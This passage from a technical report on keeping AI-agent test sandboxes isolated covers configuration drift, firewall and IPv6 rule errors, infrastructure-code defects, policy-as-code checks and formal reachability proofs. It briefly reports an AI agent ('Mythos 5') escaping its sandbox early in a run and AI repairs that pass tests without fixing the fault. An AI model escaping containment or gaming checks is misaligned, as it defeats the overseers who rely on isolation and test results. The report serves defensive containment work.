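Software can also cause errors. *RIVA* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to detect drift, describes how bugs in a tool or inconsistencies in a cloud provider's interface can leave a new resource with missing or incorrect settings and no error message. The paper counts this as drift, which it resembles, but a resource that was wrong from the start is an initial misconfiguration. Automatic scaling can also change settings later without anyone's involvement.

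Sometimes the error is a failure to make a change. *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* describes the breach at the credit agency Equifax, where nobody had installed an update that had been available for months. The company blamed an employee for forgetting it. Comparing declared and actual settings would not necessarily have revealed the missing update.

### Attempts to measure drift

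Recent papers on drift mostly test tools, using drift that the researchers created themselves. Yang and colleagues introduced 372 changes into five projects built with Terraform, the leading infrastructure-as-code tool, to test whether their system could update the files correctly. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, made 62 changes in an Amazon test account with 847 resources. Only eight of the changes affected security, while 34 were routine automatic scaling. His tool ranks changes by severity, which reduced the number of alerts from 62 to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes (88 percent, although the paper reports 94). Neither experiment can show how often settings drift in practice, because the researchers chose the number and type of changes.

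In this literature, only vendors directly estimate how common drift is. Bhagvanthakur cites a 2024 report by Firefly, which sells drift detection, for the claim that two thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week. Even if this figure is accurate, it is hard to use because it counts organisations rather than settings, and a large organisation may have thousands of resources. It is also unclear how many of the changes mattered, since a changed label can count as drift just as an opened firewall can.

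In Firefly's *The Agentic Era Widened IaC's Maturity Gap* (2026), 83 percent of teams still rely on human approval, manually run scripts or manual changes. Manual changes can cause drift, but human approval may well prevent it, so the combined figure is not a drift rate. Firefly's *Chaos Under Control* reports that drift often goes undetected and that teams often fail to fix the drift they detect. *The State of Infrastructure Drift*, a talk published by HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, draws on more than 50 interviews and 150 survey responses. It lists human input, poor configuration and unwanted changes by applications as causes. People who agree to talk about drift have probably had trouble with it, so the sample is unlikely to be typical.

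Two practical observations from the tool papers are more useful than the survey figures. The first is that a report of no drift is reassuring only if the operator knows that the check ran everywhere. Bhagvanthakur's tool initially failed to scan 80 percent of the workspaces in his test account because files with required values were missing. After he fixed this, it could still scan only 85 percent.

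The second is that Terraform compares only the resources it already manages, so it does not detect a subnet that somebody creates by hand. Commercial tools try to solve this by scanning the whole cloud account, but frequent scans are slow and can exceed the provider's request limits. Yang and colleagues instead use the provider's audit log, which records changes no matter which tool made them. This matters to a sandbox operator because a new gateway or network connection could break the isolation without altering any resource in the Terraform files.

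Terraform can also undo a repair, because applying its files overwrites manual changes to the resources it manages. If an engineer closes an opening by hand during an emergency but doesn't correct the file, the next update reopens it.

### How long errors last

Cable and colleagues have the most useful data on duration. They set up 35 vulnerable Amazon storage buckets as bait. Strangers began sending requests within 24 hours, but Amazon took four months to warn the researchers.

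Many owners are slow to react to warnings. The researchers found 4,769 public buckets in which somebody had left messages, mostly warnings that anyone could write to the bucket. In 46 percent of them, the owner kept uploading files afterwards, between one week and eight years later. Recent warnings seemed to help a little. Buckets with a warning from 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to become private or disappear within a month as comparable buckets without one, while those with a warning from 2019 or earlier were up to seven times less likely to do so. This suggests that owners tend to fix an error soon or not at all, although part of the effect is selection, because buckets that owners had fixed quickly were no longer in the sample.

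Cable and colleagues found that newer or recently updated Amazon buckets were more likely to be vulnerable than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if errors simply accumulated with age. Buckets created or updated in the past year were on average 1.6 times as likely to be vulnerable as those from five years earlier, and four times as likely as those from ten years earlier. The researchers suspect that Amazon's increasingly complex permissions are partly responsible. They found no such trend at Google.

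This result doesn't rule out drift. The researchers compared different buckets at one time rather than following the same buckets over the years, so an owner could have opened an old bucket during a recent update. But the result suggests that replacing old systems with new ones is no protection if the new ones are harder to configure. The study also shows the limits of one-off campaigns, because the share of vulnerable buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, when Amazon launched a service for detecting exposed data and published advice on bucket security, but began to rise again within a year.

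### Errors in firewall rules

The main studies of firewall rules come from Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) analysed 37 rule sets for Check Point firewalls that companies and other organisations had used in 2000 and 2001. Wool did not know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do, so he looked for 12 violations of widely accepted practice. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half the firewalls.

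Wool's second study covers 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) defines 36 types of error, of which 21 concern inbound traffic and only nine concern outbound traffic. The results for outbound traffic were nevertheless worse. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) reports that more than 80 percent of the firewalls let over 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, and more than 60 percent allowed outbound file-sharing services. More than 60 percent also had a rule that let some group of machines reach any destination using any service.

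Wool found that complicated rule sets contain more errors. For Check Point firewalls, he measures complexity, FC, as the number of rules multiplied by the number of network interfaces, plus the number of named addresses and groups. For Cisco firewalls, FC is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. The average relationship is roughly

number of error types ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10.

A firewall with a firewall complexity (FC) score of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 error types, and one with a score of 10,000 about 22. A small Check Point firewall with 20 rules, three interfaces and 40 named addresses has an FC of 100 and would have about six. Wool therefore recommends a separate small firewall for each new subnet, rather than adding rules to a central one. But the relationship is a correlation, and complexity may also reflect other differences, such as a firewall's age or the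 number of people who have managed it.

His two studies had different results on whether newer software reduces errors. In the first, firewalls running newer versions averaged 7.2 errors, compared with 9.6 for older ones. Check Point had changed several defaults in the newer versions, but the changes applied only to new rule sets, so an organisation that upgraded an existing firewall kept its old, insecure rules. The second study covered only rules that users write themselves, and it found no significant improvement. Better defaults therefore seem to help only with the settings they control, and only if operators write a new rule set.

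The sample is small and not random. The rule sets came from organisations that wanted an audit, and some of them apparently found their firewalls too complex to manage. Wool acknowledges this bias. He is also a co-founder of AlgoSec, which sells the software he used for the analysis. *Firewall Rule Complexity Studies*, by flyingpenguin, criticises this conflict of interest and the sample size. All the data are more than 20 years old and predate modern cloud networks and containers.

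Companies usually want their employees to have internet access, so Wool does not count ordinary outbound web browsing as an error. A firewall that let every machine reach every website could pass all nine of his outbound checks, but it would be useless around a sandbox. His figures show that operators often neglect outbound rules, but even with a perfect sample of company firewalls, they could not show how often a default-deny policy fails when somebody has tried to set one up.

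### Rules that cover only one type of address

The internet uses two types of address, the older IPv4 and the newer IPv6, and many machines have both. A firewall often needs separate rules for each type. In *Don't Forget to Lock the Back Door!* (2016), Czyz, Luckie and colleagues tested whether operators apply the same restrictions to both. They sent connection requests to about 25,000 routers and 520,000 servers that had already answered a simple test message at both types of address.

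Of the routers tested, 26 percent accepted IPv6 connections to at least one service that was closed over IPv4, and 18 percent accepted IPv4 connections to at least one service that was closed over IPv6. Routers were more than twice as likely to accept remote logins over IPv6 than over IPv4, and nearly four times as likely to answer requests from a network management protocol. The differences were usually smaller for servers, but 26 percent still had at least one service open only over IPv6.

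Unlike most field studies, this one also examined whether the difference was intentional. The researchers contacted 16 network operators they knew, and 12 replied. All 12 confirmed that it was unintentional, and ten began to correct it immediately. One operator explained that it had followed security instructions that covered only IPv4. Another had used a firewall tool with no option for IPv6. That operator also had a standard IPv6 policy but had missed one device, which it had installed with IPv4 alone and later upgraded.

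That device is one of the few documented examples of a system that a later change exposed. Its IPv4 rules stayed correct, but they no longer covered every way to reach the device after a second was added. A cloud provider or an engineer could expose a sandbox in the same way by enabling IPv6 on a network whose firewall rules cover only IPv4 addresses.

The researchers repeated their tests every two weeks for about six months and found little difference between the results, so the openings persisted overall. Individual machines may still have changed, since some operators could have closed openings while others created new ones. The errors also tended to affect whole networks. Within a typical block of addresses, an average of at least 90 percent of the machines had the same combination of open and closed access for a given service. This suggests that shared policies and procedures caused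 the errors more than isolated slips did.

The sample includes only machines with DNS names, which the researchers think are better run than average, so the true rate may be higher. The data are from 2015, when IPv6 was less common. The study tested only inbound connections, though an operator who forgets IPv6 in one direction may well forget it in the other.

### Classes of outbound gap

Field evidence is also thin for container networks. Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's network software can't enforce it, so an operator who reads only the policy can't tell whether it has any effect.

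The field studies suggest the following classes of gap for a sandbox operator to check. Several are inferred from inbound or storage errors that have an outbound equivalent, so the figures are evidence that people make this kind of mistake, not estimates of how common it is in sandboxes.

| Class of gap | Evidence from deployed systems | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No default deny | Over 60 percent of Wool's firewalls had a rule allowing any service to any destination | Whether a connection that no rule mentions fails |
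| Exceptions that are too broad | Wool lists rules that open more than 2,000 outbound ports | Whether each permitted port and destination has a current purpose |
| Too many permitted senders | Over 80 percent of the same firewalls let more than 256 addresses send email | Whether only the intended gateway or proxy can use a permitted service |
| Missing IPv6 rules | 26 percent of routers had a service open only over IPv6, as Czyz and colleagues found | Whether both types of address are blocked |
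| Built-in rules | Wool's first study describes default options that allowed name lookups and network control messages everywhere | The rules that the product adds, as well as those that staff wrote |
| Neighbouring networks | In the same study, rules meant for internet access often also opened paths to other internal networks | Whether any network within reach has its own way out |
| Wrong routes | Accurics found exposures from routing rules at most organisations | The route tables in force, including those of shared gateways |
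| Resources outside the files | Terraform cannot detect new resources that somebody creates by hand, as Yang and colleagues explain | A full inventory of gateways, subnets and interfaces in the account |
| Permission to change the rules | Cable and colleagues found 636 private buckets whose permissions anyone could change | Which accounts and programs can alter routes, rules and permissions |
| Names that change hands | Continella and colleagues found 13 websites that loaded files from buckets that no longer existed | Who controls each name on the allowlist today |
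| Policies without effect | Kubernetes can accept a policy that nothing enforces | Whether a connection that the policy forbids really fails |

Some of these gaps appear in configuration files, and others only on the running system or in a different account. The last two can exist even when every file matches the running system.

### How far the figures apply to sandboxes

The percentages for buckets and company firewalls don't carry over directly to sandboxes, whose operators want much stricter limits. Stricter limits make the rules simpler, which should mean fewer errors if Wool's relationship holds. But they also mean that a single exception can be a complete failure, where a company might consider it a minor weakness.

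Frequent rebuilding undoes changes inside a container but doesn't fix an error in the template, because every new sandbox inherits it. Such errors will be clustered, as they were in the networks that Czyz and colleagues tested. If one template in ten is wrong, the share of exposed runs may still differ from one in ten, because an organisation that uses a single template will have either all of its runs exposed or none.

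The long durations in the field studies remain relevant for the layers that sandboxes share. Suppose that openings appear in a shared layer λ times a year at random and that each lasts for a time D. A run of length T will then coincide with an average of

λ(T + D)

openings, because it meets every opening that begins during the run and every earlier one that is still there when the run starts.

If one opening occurs each year and lasts 120 days, a 24-hour run overlaps with an average of 0.33 openings. Shortening the run to one hour hardly changes this. If somebody closes each opening within ten minutes, the average for a 24-hour run falls to about 0.003, and shortening the run to an hour reduces it by a further factor of 20. The rate of one opening a year is an assumption, since no testing organisation appears to have published a rate, but the formula shows why time to repair matters so much.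 The fault in Irregular's environments was present in both January and June 2026, so if it was continuous, it lasted far longer than any single run.

The biggest difference between a sandbox and an ordinary cloud account is that the agent is already inside the sandbox and may be searching for a way out. Many errors in the field do no harm because nobody exploits them. Cable and colleagues' bait buckets received 563 requests in about four months, but nobody tried to write to the buckets, even though the settings allowed it. An agent that has failed at its assigned task has a reason to try whatever it can reach, and Mythos 5 got out so early in its run that even an opening of a few minutes may be long enough. For a given number of openings, a sandbox is therefore likely to have more harmful incidents than an ordinary cloud account.

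Testing organisations could produce better estimates by recording whether forbidden connections failed at the start and end of every run. Comparing the two results would help distinguish drift from initial misconfiguration. If an organisation tested 1,000 independently configured sandboxes and found none open, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such sandboxes are open at the time of the test. Testing 1,000 copies of one template would not support that conclusion, because the copies would share the same errors.

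## Studies of infrastructure code and policy-as-code checks

Field studies measure running systems, usually without access to the files that define them. Other researchers have studied infrastructure code, the tools that turn it into servers and networks, and the scanners that check it for mistakes. Much of this code is public, so the samples are large and others can check the results. However, the code shows only a system's declared state.

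### From a file to a running network

Yang and colleagues explain that Terraform works with three descriptions of the same infrastructure. Engineers write configuration files that list the resources they want, such as a subnet, a virtual machine and a security group (a set of firewall rules for a machine). A state file records the resources that Terraform has created and the attributes it last found. The third description is the live state held by the cloud provider. The provider has no central list of resources, so a program has to query each service and region separately and can easily overlook an unexpected gateway.

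To make a change, an engineer edits the files and runs the plan command. Terraform looks up the current attributes of the resources it manages, compares them with the files and lists the actions that would remove the differences. The apply command carries out these actions through the provider's interface and updates the state file. Terraform does not run between commands, so it does not alert anyone when drift occurs.

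Ansible, Puppet and Chef mostly configure the inside of a machine, including its files, packages and services. A sandbox may need both kinds of tool, for example Terraform for the subnet and Ansible for the host's firewall. Kubernetes, by contrast, continually compares the declared and actual states and corrects differences, but only for objects inside the cluster.

Besides manual changes, an update that fails halfway can make the deployed infrastructure differ from its Terraform files. Terraform sends the provider many separate requests and does not undo the earlier ones when a later one fails. If an update adds a route to the internet and then fails before it tightens the firewall, the network is more open than either the old or the new files specify. Drift can also occur when a second set of Terraform files changes the same resources.

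The silent errors that *RIVA* describes can also leave a network open. In one example, a machine starts without its intended security group while Terraform reports success. In Amazon's cloud, such a machine would normally get the network's default group, which allows all outbound traffic unless somebody has changed its rules.

### Defects in the tools

In *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program*, Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2024) collected 24,807 resolved bug reports about software for Ansible, Puppet and Chef, and analysed a random sample of 360. In 37 percent of the sample, the program stopped with an error message from an outside command or service, and in another 25 percent it crashed, both of which an operator would notice. In 27 percent, the program failed silently, reporting success but leaving the system in the wrong state.

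Users discovered most of these silent errors when a service broke, so the sample, like the support records of storage customers, probably underrepresents errors that expose a system without breaking it.

One of the silent errors was in a Puppet module that installs the Redis database. The module finished normally but let every user on the machine read the file containing the database password. Another module updated a service's settings file without restarting the service, which kept running with its old settings. The same mistake in a host firewall module would leave the old rules in force after the new ones were written to disk, and a check that only compared the file with its declared contents would miss the problem.

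Drosos and colleagues also found that 52 percent of the bugs depended on the machine's state before the program ran. A template that passes its tests on a clean machine may therefore fail on one that has already been used, which is a reason to build each sandbox from scratch instead of updating an old one.

Tools can also have defects in the step that compares the declared and actual states. Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2024), in *State Reconciliation Defects in Infrastructure as Code*, searched 53,195 code changes and 31,505 issue reports from the Ansible project and found 5,110 defects in this process. The largest group, 1,866 defects, concerned the inventory, the list of machines and other resources to manage. In 562 cases (11 percent), Ansible failed to determine the current state or identified it incorrectly. Another 458 involved wrong routing rules, addresses or ports, and 250 involved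 access control, including one in the code that sets up security groups in Microsoft's cloud.

A tool that misreads the current state can report that nothing has drifted when something has. The counts don't show how likely this is in any one run, because they cover years of development and include defects that developers have already fixed. Classifying the defects also took some judgement. The two people who did it agreed poorly at first about which ones concerned reconciliation, and agreed well only after discussing the criteria.

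Neither study covers Terraform. Hassan and colleagues expect to find the same categories there because it works similarly, while Drosos and colleagues leave the question open.

### Weaknesses in scripts and manifests

Studies of the code that users write have mostly looked for security smells, recurring patterns that suggest a weakness. According to *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), Rahman and colleagues compiled the first widely used list in 2019, identifying seven kinds of smell from 1,726 Puppet scripts. A follow-up, *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019), ran an automatic detector on 50,323 scripts and found 46,600 smells, including 7,849 hard-coded passwords.

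Four kinds of smell appear in all three languages: hard-coded secrets, suspicious comments, unencrypted web connections and unrestricted IP addresses. Only the last concerns who can reach a system, and it applies to inbound traffic. *GLITCH* (2022), which describes a smell detector for several languages, explains that a service bound to the address 0.0.0.0 can accept connections from every possible network. A missing outbound restriction is harder for a smell detector to find because there is no suspicious text to match.

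Research on Kubernetes manifests, the files that declare what should run in a cluster, has a similar emphasis. Rahman and colleagues examined more than 2,000 manifests from 92 open-source repositories and found 11 categories of misconfiguration. *The Kubernetes Security Landscape* (2024) summarises a study of open-source manifests in which 58 percent of the misconfigurations were unencrypted web connections, 16 percent were hard-coded secrets and 10 percent were missing security contexts. The first two have little to do with isolation, but a missing security context could help an agent break out to the host, because security contexts limit a container's privileges.

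*Inside Job* (2025) is more relevant because it examines network paths inside a cluster, which an attacker can use to move from one container to the next. Such a path matters for a sandbox when a neighbouring container has internet access that the sandbox lacks. The researchers analysed 287 open-source applications from six organisations as deployed in a cluster and found 634 network misconfigurations, most of which existing tools could not detect.

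Public code may differ from a testing organisation's private code, but the types of defect seem similar. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, confirmed that the eight defect categories from an earlier study of Puppet also apply to newer tools that use ordinary programming languages. Errors in configuration data were frequent in both open-source and proprietary projects, while security defects were infrequent but persistent.

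### How a policy check works

Engineers use configuration files to describe what they want to build, and policy-as-code to write rules about what nobody may build in a form that a program can test. Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, studied 399 repositories that use policy-as-code tools. Open Policy Agent (OPA) was the most common, appearing in 29 percent of the repositories and accounting for 62 percent of all policy files.

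OPA takes two inputs: rules in a language called Rego and a description of the configuration in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A check before deployment has four steps:

1. The engineer runs Terraform's plan command and converts the plan to JSON.
2. OPA searches the plan for resources that match the conditions of a rule, such as a machine without a required label.
3. OPA returns a decision, which can be to allow, warn or deny, often with a message naming the resource.
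4. The system that requested the decision acts on it, for example by refusing to apply the plan.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), OPA returns its decision to the system that queried it and is independent of that system. OPA doesn't block anything itself, so a pipeline that runs the check but has no instruction to stop after a denial will apply the plan anyway.

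Kubernetes can apply the same rules later, at a stage called admission control. When somebody tries to create or change an object in the cluster, Kubernetes first sends the request to the policy engine and rejects it if the engine denies it. This covers changes that bypass the pipeline, but only if they go through Kubernetes.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *RegoMender*, searched 2,847 repositories and collected 1,159 real defects in Rego policies. In one example, a rule should reject any container without three required labels. It correctly rejects a container that has some labels but not all three. But if the container has no label field, part of the rule becomes undefined, so OPA returns no denial and the container passes.

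A sandbox policy can fail in the same way. Suppose a rule checks a list of outbound permissions for forbidden destinations. A file with no such list passes because it has no entries to reject. If the platform allows all traffic by default, as Docker Compose does, the approved sandbox has no traffic restrictions. The policy should therefore require an explicit restriction as well as prohibit forbidden destinations.

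Of the 1,159 defects, 196 (17 percent) passed the syntax check and were found only because a test of the policy's behaviour failed. Zhang and colleagues included only defects that a syntax check or test exposed, so their sample leaves out policies that allow too much but have no test that would reveal this.

### Misses and false alarms

General-purpose scanners come with hundreds of ready-made rules, but an operator who relies on these alone may miss many misconfigurations. In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) tested ten scanners on 241 manifests, each of which broke exactly one of 79 security recommendations. The scanners each found between 24 and 54 percent of the 79 problems.

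The scanners did worse on network policies. No scanner found more than two of the five problems in this category, and six found none. The table shows the four scanners that found any, along with KICS and Trivy, which had the best overall scores. Its last column gives the share of alerts that were correct, calculated from the published coverage (the share of problems found) and the F1 score, which combines the two shares.

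| Scanner | Built-in rules | Problems found | Network problems found (of 5) | Correct alerts, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 54% | 0 | 100% |
| Trivy | 169 | 53% | 0 | 100% |
| Polaris | 44 | 52% | 2 | 68% |
| Kubescape | 262 | 43% | 1 | 55% |
| KubeLinter | 63 | 30% | 1 | 100% |
| kube-score | 39 | 25% | 2 | 59% |

The test was generous in crediting a scanner with finding a problem if it detected any of several variants, but strict in counting even a reasonable alert as false if it pointed to the wrong place in the file. Five network problems are also too few for a precise comparison. Still, a clean report from the best scanner overall would have provided no evidence about network policies.

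Severity ratings also differ between scanners. When a container lacked the setting that prevents it from changing its own system files, the ratings ranged from 0.1 to 9.5 on a ten-point scale. An operator who reviews only serious alerts would see or miss this problem depending on the scanner.

A similar trade-off between misses and false alarms appears in scanners for GitHub Actions, a service that many projects use to build and deploy software. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) reports that 57 percent of the alerts from the scanner poutine were correct, but that it found only 11 percent of the weaknesses. Another scanner, zizmor, found 59 percent of the weaknesses, but only 23 percent of its alerts were correct.

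Krieger and colleagues used each scanner's default rules, but an operator can add others. Custom rules suit a sandbox because its operator can treat every destination outside a short list as an error, without having to distinguish thousands of legitimate connections from a few dangerous ones as a company must. Such a rule should produce few false alarms.

A policy-as-code check has to examine the right combination of settings. A firewall rule that allows all traffic is dangerous in a subnet with a route to the internet but harmless in one without. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) notes that the scanner Checkov can test several related resources together, which a scanner that reads each resource separately can't do.

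### A port opened at hour nine

Suppose an agent runs in a sandbox for 24 hours and reaches the model through a proxy at the internal address 10.0.5.10 on port 443. The sandbox shares its subnet and security group with other tests. The subnet has a route to the internet, so only the security group can stop the agent from reaching it.

Before launch, the pipeline gives OPA the Terraform plan. The policy checks the outbound rules that each security group will have after the apply and returns a denial for any destination other than the proxy on port 443. The group's only outbound rule allows traffic to the proxy on that port, so OPA returns no denials and the pipeline applies the plan.

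At hour nine, a download fails in one of the other tests. An engineer opens the cloud console and lets the group connect to any address on port 443. The download works and the engineer moves on, but the agent can now reach every ordinary website.

| Check | Data it uses | Does it detect the open port? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the code | Files in the repository | No, because the files have not changed |
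| Policy on the saved plan | The plan from before launch | No, because the same input gives the same result |
| Kubernetes admission control | Requests to the cluster | No, because the engineer used the cloud console |
| New Terraform plan | Files and live attributes of managed resources | Yes, if the files list the rules as part of the group |
| Same policy on the new plan | The state expected after the next apply | No, because the next apply would remove the new rule |
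| Policy on the live state | Rules now in force at the provider | Yes, at the next scan |
| Audit-log trigger | The provider's record of the change | Yes, once the record arrives |

A new Terraform plan does not always show a firewall rule that an engineer added outside the configuration files, because Terraform lets engineers declare rules in two ways. If the rules are part of the security group, the extra rule changes a resource that Terraform manages, and the plan includes the rule's removal. If each rule is a separate resource, the extra rule is a new resource that is not in the files, and an ordinary plan includes no action on it.

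Running the original policy on the new plan is an easy mistake. In Foalem and colleagues' example, the policy checks the values a resource will have after the plan is applied. This is sensible before launch, when the plan is about to be applied. At hour nine, these are the values the resource would have after a repair that nobody has made, so the policy approves the plan while the port is open.

A policy check on the live state can also miss an open sandbox, because the provider's description of a security group uses different field names from a Terraform plan. A rule written for the plan may find none of its fields in the live data, become undefined and return no denials, as in the label example. Operators can guard against this by regularly running the check on a description of a sandbox they know is open and confirming that it returns a denial.

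Timing matters as well. If scans take place at intervals of S and an opening lasts for a shorter time d, the chance that a scan catches it is

d / S.

An hourly scan has a one-in-six chance of catching a port that is open for ten minutes. If the port stays open, the scan finds it after 30 minutes on average. More frequent scans are practical for a small sandbox, since Bhagvanthakur found that scanning a Terraform project with 21 resources took 4.2 seconds. In his experiment, the unfiltered plan showed all eight security changes, while the severity filter missed one, so an operator with few Terraform resources can do without the filter.

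An audit log can show that a port was opened, even briefly, because it records both the change and its reversal. But records can arrive out of order, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a program that reconstructs the current rules from the log may get them wrong. It is safer to scan the live state whenever a relevant record arrives, and to mark the run for review even if the port has closed by then. The log also covers only changes made through the provider's interface, so it would not show an agent taking control of its virtual machine and rewriting the firewall inside it.

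If the files had allowed internet access from the beginning, a new plan would show no difference, but the policy check would reject the files before launch because it tests them against the isolation requirement. Policy-as-code is therefore better suited than drift detection to the kind of fault that the 2026 incidents probably involved. It would work best if the AI developer wrote the policy and the outside firm wrote the files, because the check would then reveal whether the two had different ideas of what the sandbox may contact.

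All of these checks examine settings, but whether a packet can get through depends on how those settings combine across the whole network, which formal methods can analyze.

### AI agents for detecting and repairing drift

Yang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the audit log, works out what an engineer changed by hand, and writes the change into the Terraform files. On their 372 test cases, it produced a correct update within three attempts 97 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a general-purpose agent. With one attempt, the figures were 80 and 49 percent.

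The system is a poor fit for a sandbox because it assumes that every manual change was intended and belongs in the files. The researchers leave the problem of identifying which changes should be reversed to future work. After hour nine in the example, the system would add the open port to the declared state. Later plans would then show no drift, and every sandbox built from the files would have the same port open.

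The system also removes temporary changes from the log before it analyses the rest. If an engineer attaches a gateway and later detaches it, the system discards both records. This is reasonable when the goal is accurate files, but a sandbox must stay isolated throughout the run, so its operator would need the discarded records too.

*RIVA* addresses the risk that the tools an agent uses to inspect a system may return wrong answers without reporting an error. For example, a tool may look up a machine's address in an outdated list, contact the wrong device and report that the machine is working. *RIVA* therefore has one agent choose what to verify and another devise the checks, and requires two different checks before reaching a conclusion.

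When one tool returned empty results, *RIVA* completed 50 percent of its tasks, compared with 27.3 percent for a single agent. With working tools, the figures were 43.8 and 28 percent. The single agent's average barely changed, and *RIVA* did better with a broken tool than with working ones, which suggests that the results are noisy. The clearest result is that *RIVA* lost its advantage when it could draw a conclusion from one check. When it needed three, it completed no tasks, because the test system didn't offer three ways to check the same thing.

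The tasks involved diagnosing faults in a cloud application, not finding openings in a firewall. The experiment used an open-weight model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The principle of using two independent checks doesn't depend on the model. An operator can apply it without AI by comparing the provider's list of firewall rules with the result of a real connection attempt.

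AI can also repair faulty code and policies, but a repair may pass the check without solving the problem. *TerraProbe* (2026) studies such "deceptive fixes" in Terraform code from three older models and predicts that other models with similar training will produce them too. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 77.9 percent of the faulty Rego policies passed their tests after AI agents repaired them. A repaired sandbox policy could pass all its tests and still approve an open network if the tests left out the most important cases, such as a missing list of outbound rules or an IPv6 address.

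## Formal proofs that a network is isolated

A packet leaves a sandbox only if every firewall, route table and gateway on its path lets it through. Someone who checks their settings one at a time can miss an opening that depends on several of them. A network verifier analyzes their combined effect by translating the settings into logic and searching for a packet that could travel from the sandbox to a forbidden destination. If no such packet exists, the search proves this for all possible packets at once.

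Trying out real connections can't prove that a network is isolated, because there are too many possible packets to test. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes a packet by its protocol, source and destination addresses, and source and destination ports. These five header fields take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different headers. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 600 trillion years to try them all.

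### From settings to a formula

Backes and colleagues' verifier, Tiros, analyses networks in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud. It builds a formula from a specification, a snapshot and a query. The specification describes how each type of component behaves, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. The snapshot lists one network's components and their current settings. The query describes the path to look for, such as one from a sandbox to the internet.

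The formula represents the packet as a row of unknown bits and the network as a graph. The nodes are machines, network interfaces, subnets and gateways, and the edges are the steps a packet can take between them. Each edge has a condition that the packet must meet. For example, a packet can pass from a machine's interface to its subnet only if the packet's source address is the address of that interface.

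For a sandbox, let x be a packet header. From(x) is true if x has a source address in the sandbox. Path(x) is true if the routes, firewall rules and gateways carry x to a machine outside. Allow(x) is true if the destination is on the allowlist. The sandbox has an opening if some x satisfies

From(x) ∧ Path(x) ∧ ¬Allow(x),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A program called a solver looks for such an x. Solvers of the kind known as SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) can reason about addresses as strings of bits, so they can rule out a whole range of addresses in one step.

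If the solver finds a suitable x, the formula is satisfiable, and x is the header of a concrete packet that an engineer can follow from rule to rule to see which one should have stopped it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no header meets all three conditions, which proves that the modelled network carries no packet from the sandbox to a forbidden destination. The isolation requirement, R(t) ⊆ A, then holds at the time t of the snapshot, provided that the model is accurate and no machine within reach passes traffic on.

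### Two changes that are harmless alone

Suppose a sandbox occupies the addresses 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255, written 10.0.1.0/24. The only destination on its allowlist is the proxy for the model's interface, at 10.0.5.10 on port 443, and the private network contains no other machines. The route table has no route to the internet, and the firewall's only outbound rule allows traffic to the proxy on port 443. The sandbox also has a public address, which has no effect without a route to the internet.

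One engineer then adds a default route, which covers every address without a route of its own, and points it to an internet gateway to prepare for a scenario that needs internet access. Another engineer expects the proxy to move to a new address and widens the rule on port 443 to all addresses.

Let g be true if the default route exists and w be true if the rule is wide. Path(x) requires both a route and the firewall's permission. With ∨ for "or", the conditions for a packet from the sandbox are

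Route(x) = (dst = 10.0.5.10) ∨ (g ∧ dst is public)

Firewall(x) = (port = 443) ∧ (dst = 10.0.5.10 ∨ w)

Allow(x) = (dst = 10.0.5.10) ∧ (port = 443).

A packet that passes the firewall uses port 443, so it can be off the allowlist only if its destination is not the proxy. In that case the firewall lets it through only if w is true, and the network carries it out only if g is true and the destination is public. The formula therefore reduces to

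(port = 443) ∧ (dst is public) ∧ g ∧ w.

| Default route to the internet | Port 443 open to | Solver's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The proxy | Unsatisfiable | No route, and the firewall blocks |
| Yes | The proxy | Unsatisfiable | The firewall blocks |
| No | All addresses | Unsatisfiable | No route |
| Yes | All addresses | Satisfiable | Nothing blocks |

With both changes in force, the solver might return a TCP packet from 10.0.1.5, port 40000, to 203.0.113.7, port 443. Any other public destination address would do, and this one comes from a range reserved for examples. The packet matches the new default route and the widened rule, so the engineers can see which two settings to reconsider.

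The example depends on the private network being otherwise empty. If it also contained a machine at 10.0.5.11, the widened rule alone would create an opening, and the solver would return a packet addressed to that machine.

A verifier also has to test each change together with all those already approved. If both engineers test their changes against the network as it was before either of them started, each gets a proof of isolation, but the sandbox is open once both changes are in force. OpenAI found that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes, which suggests that this risk is realistic.

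A result of "isolated" also doesn't show how close a sandbox is to being open. After the first change, one more edit would open it. The operator can find this out by using the verifier to check what would happen if the other setting changed as well.

### Verifying a whole network

A solver normally returns one offending packet. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, developed a method that returns all of them. It treats a header as a string of bits and each device as a function T. This function takes a header h that arrives at a physical port p and gives the headers that leave the device, each with its outgoing port. Another function, Γ, carries headers along the links between devices. The headers that can travel from a to b are

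R(a→b) = ⋃ Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …))),

where the union covers all paths from a to b. The calculation starts with a string of wildcards, which stands for every header. Each device then removes the headers it blocks and rewrites those it changes. If none are left at b, then a cannot reach it.

A sandbox operator would subtract the allowlist from the result and check that nothing remains. In the example above, the remainder would be every public address on port 443, so the operator would see that the sandbox is open to most of the web, not just one server.

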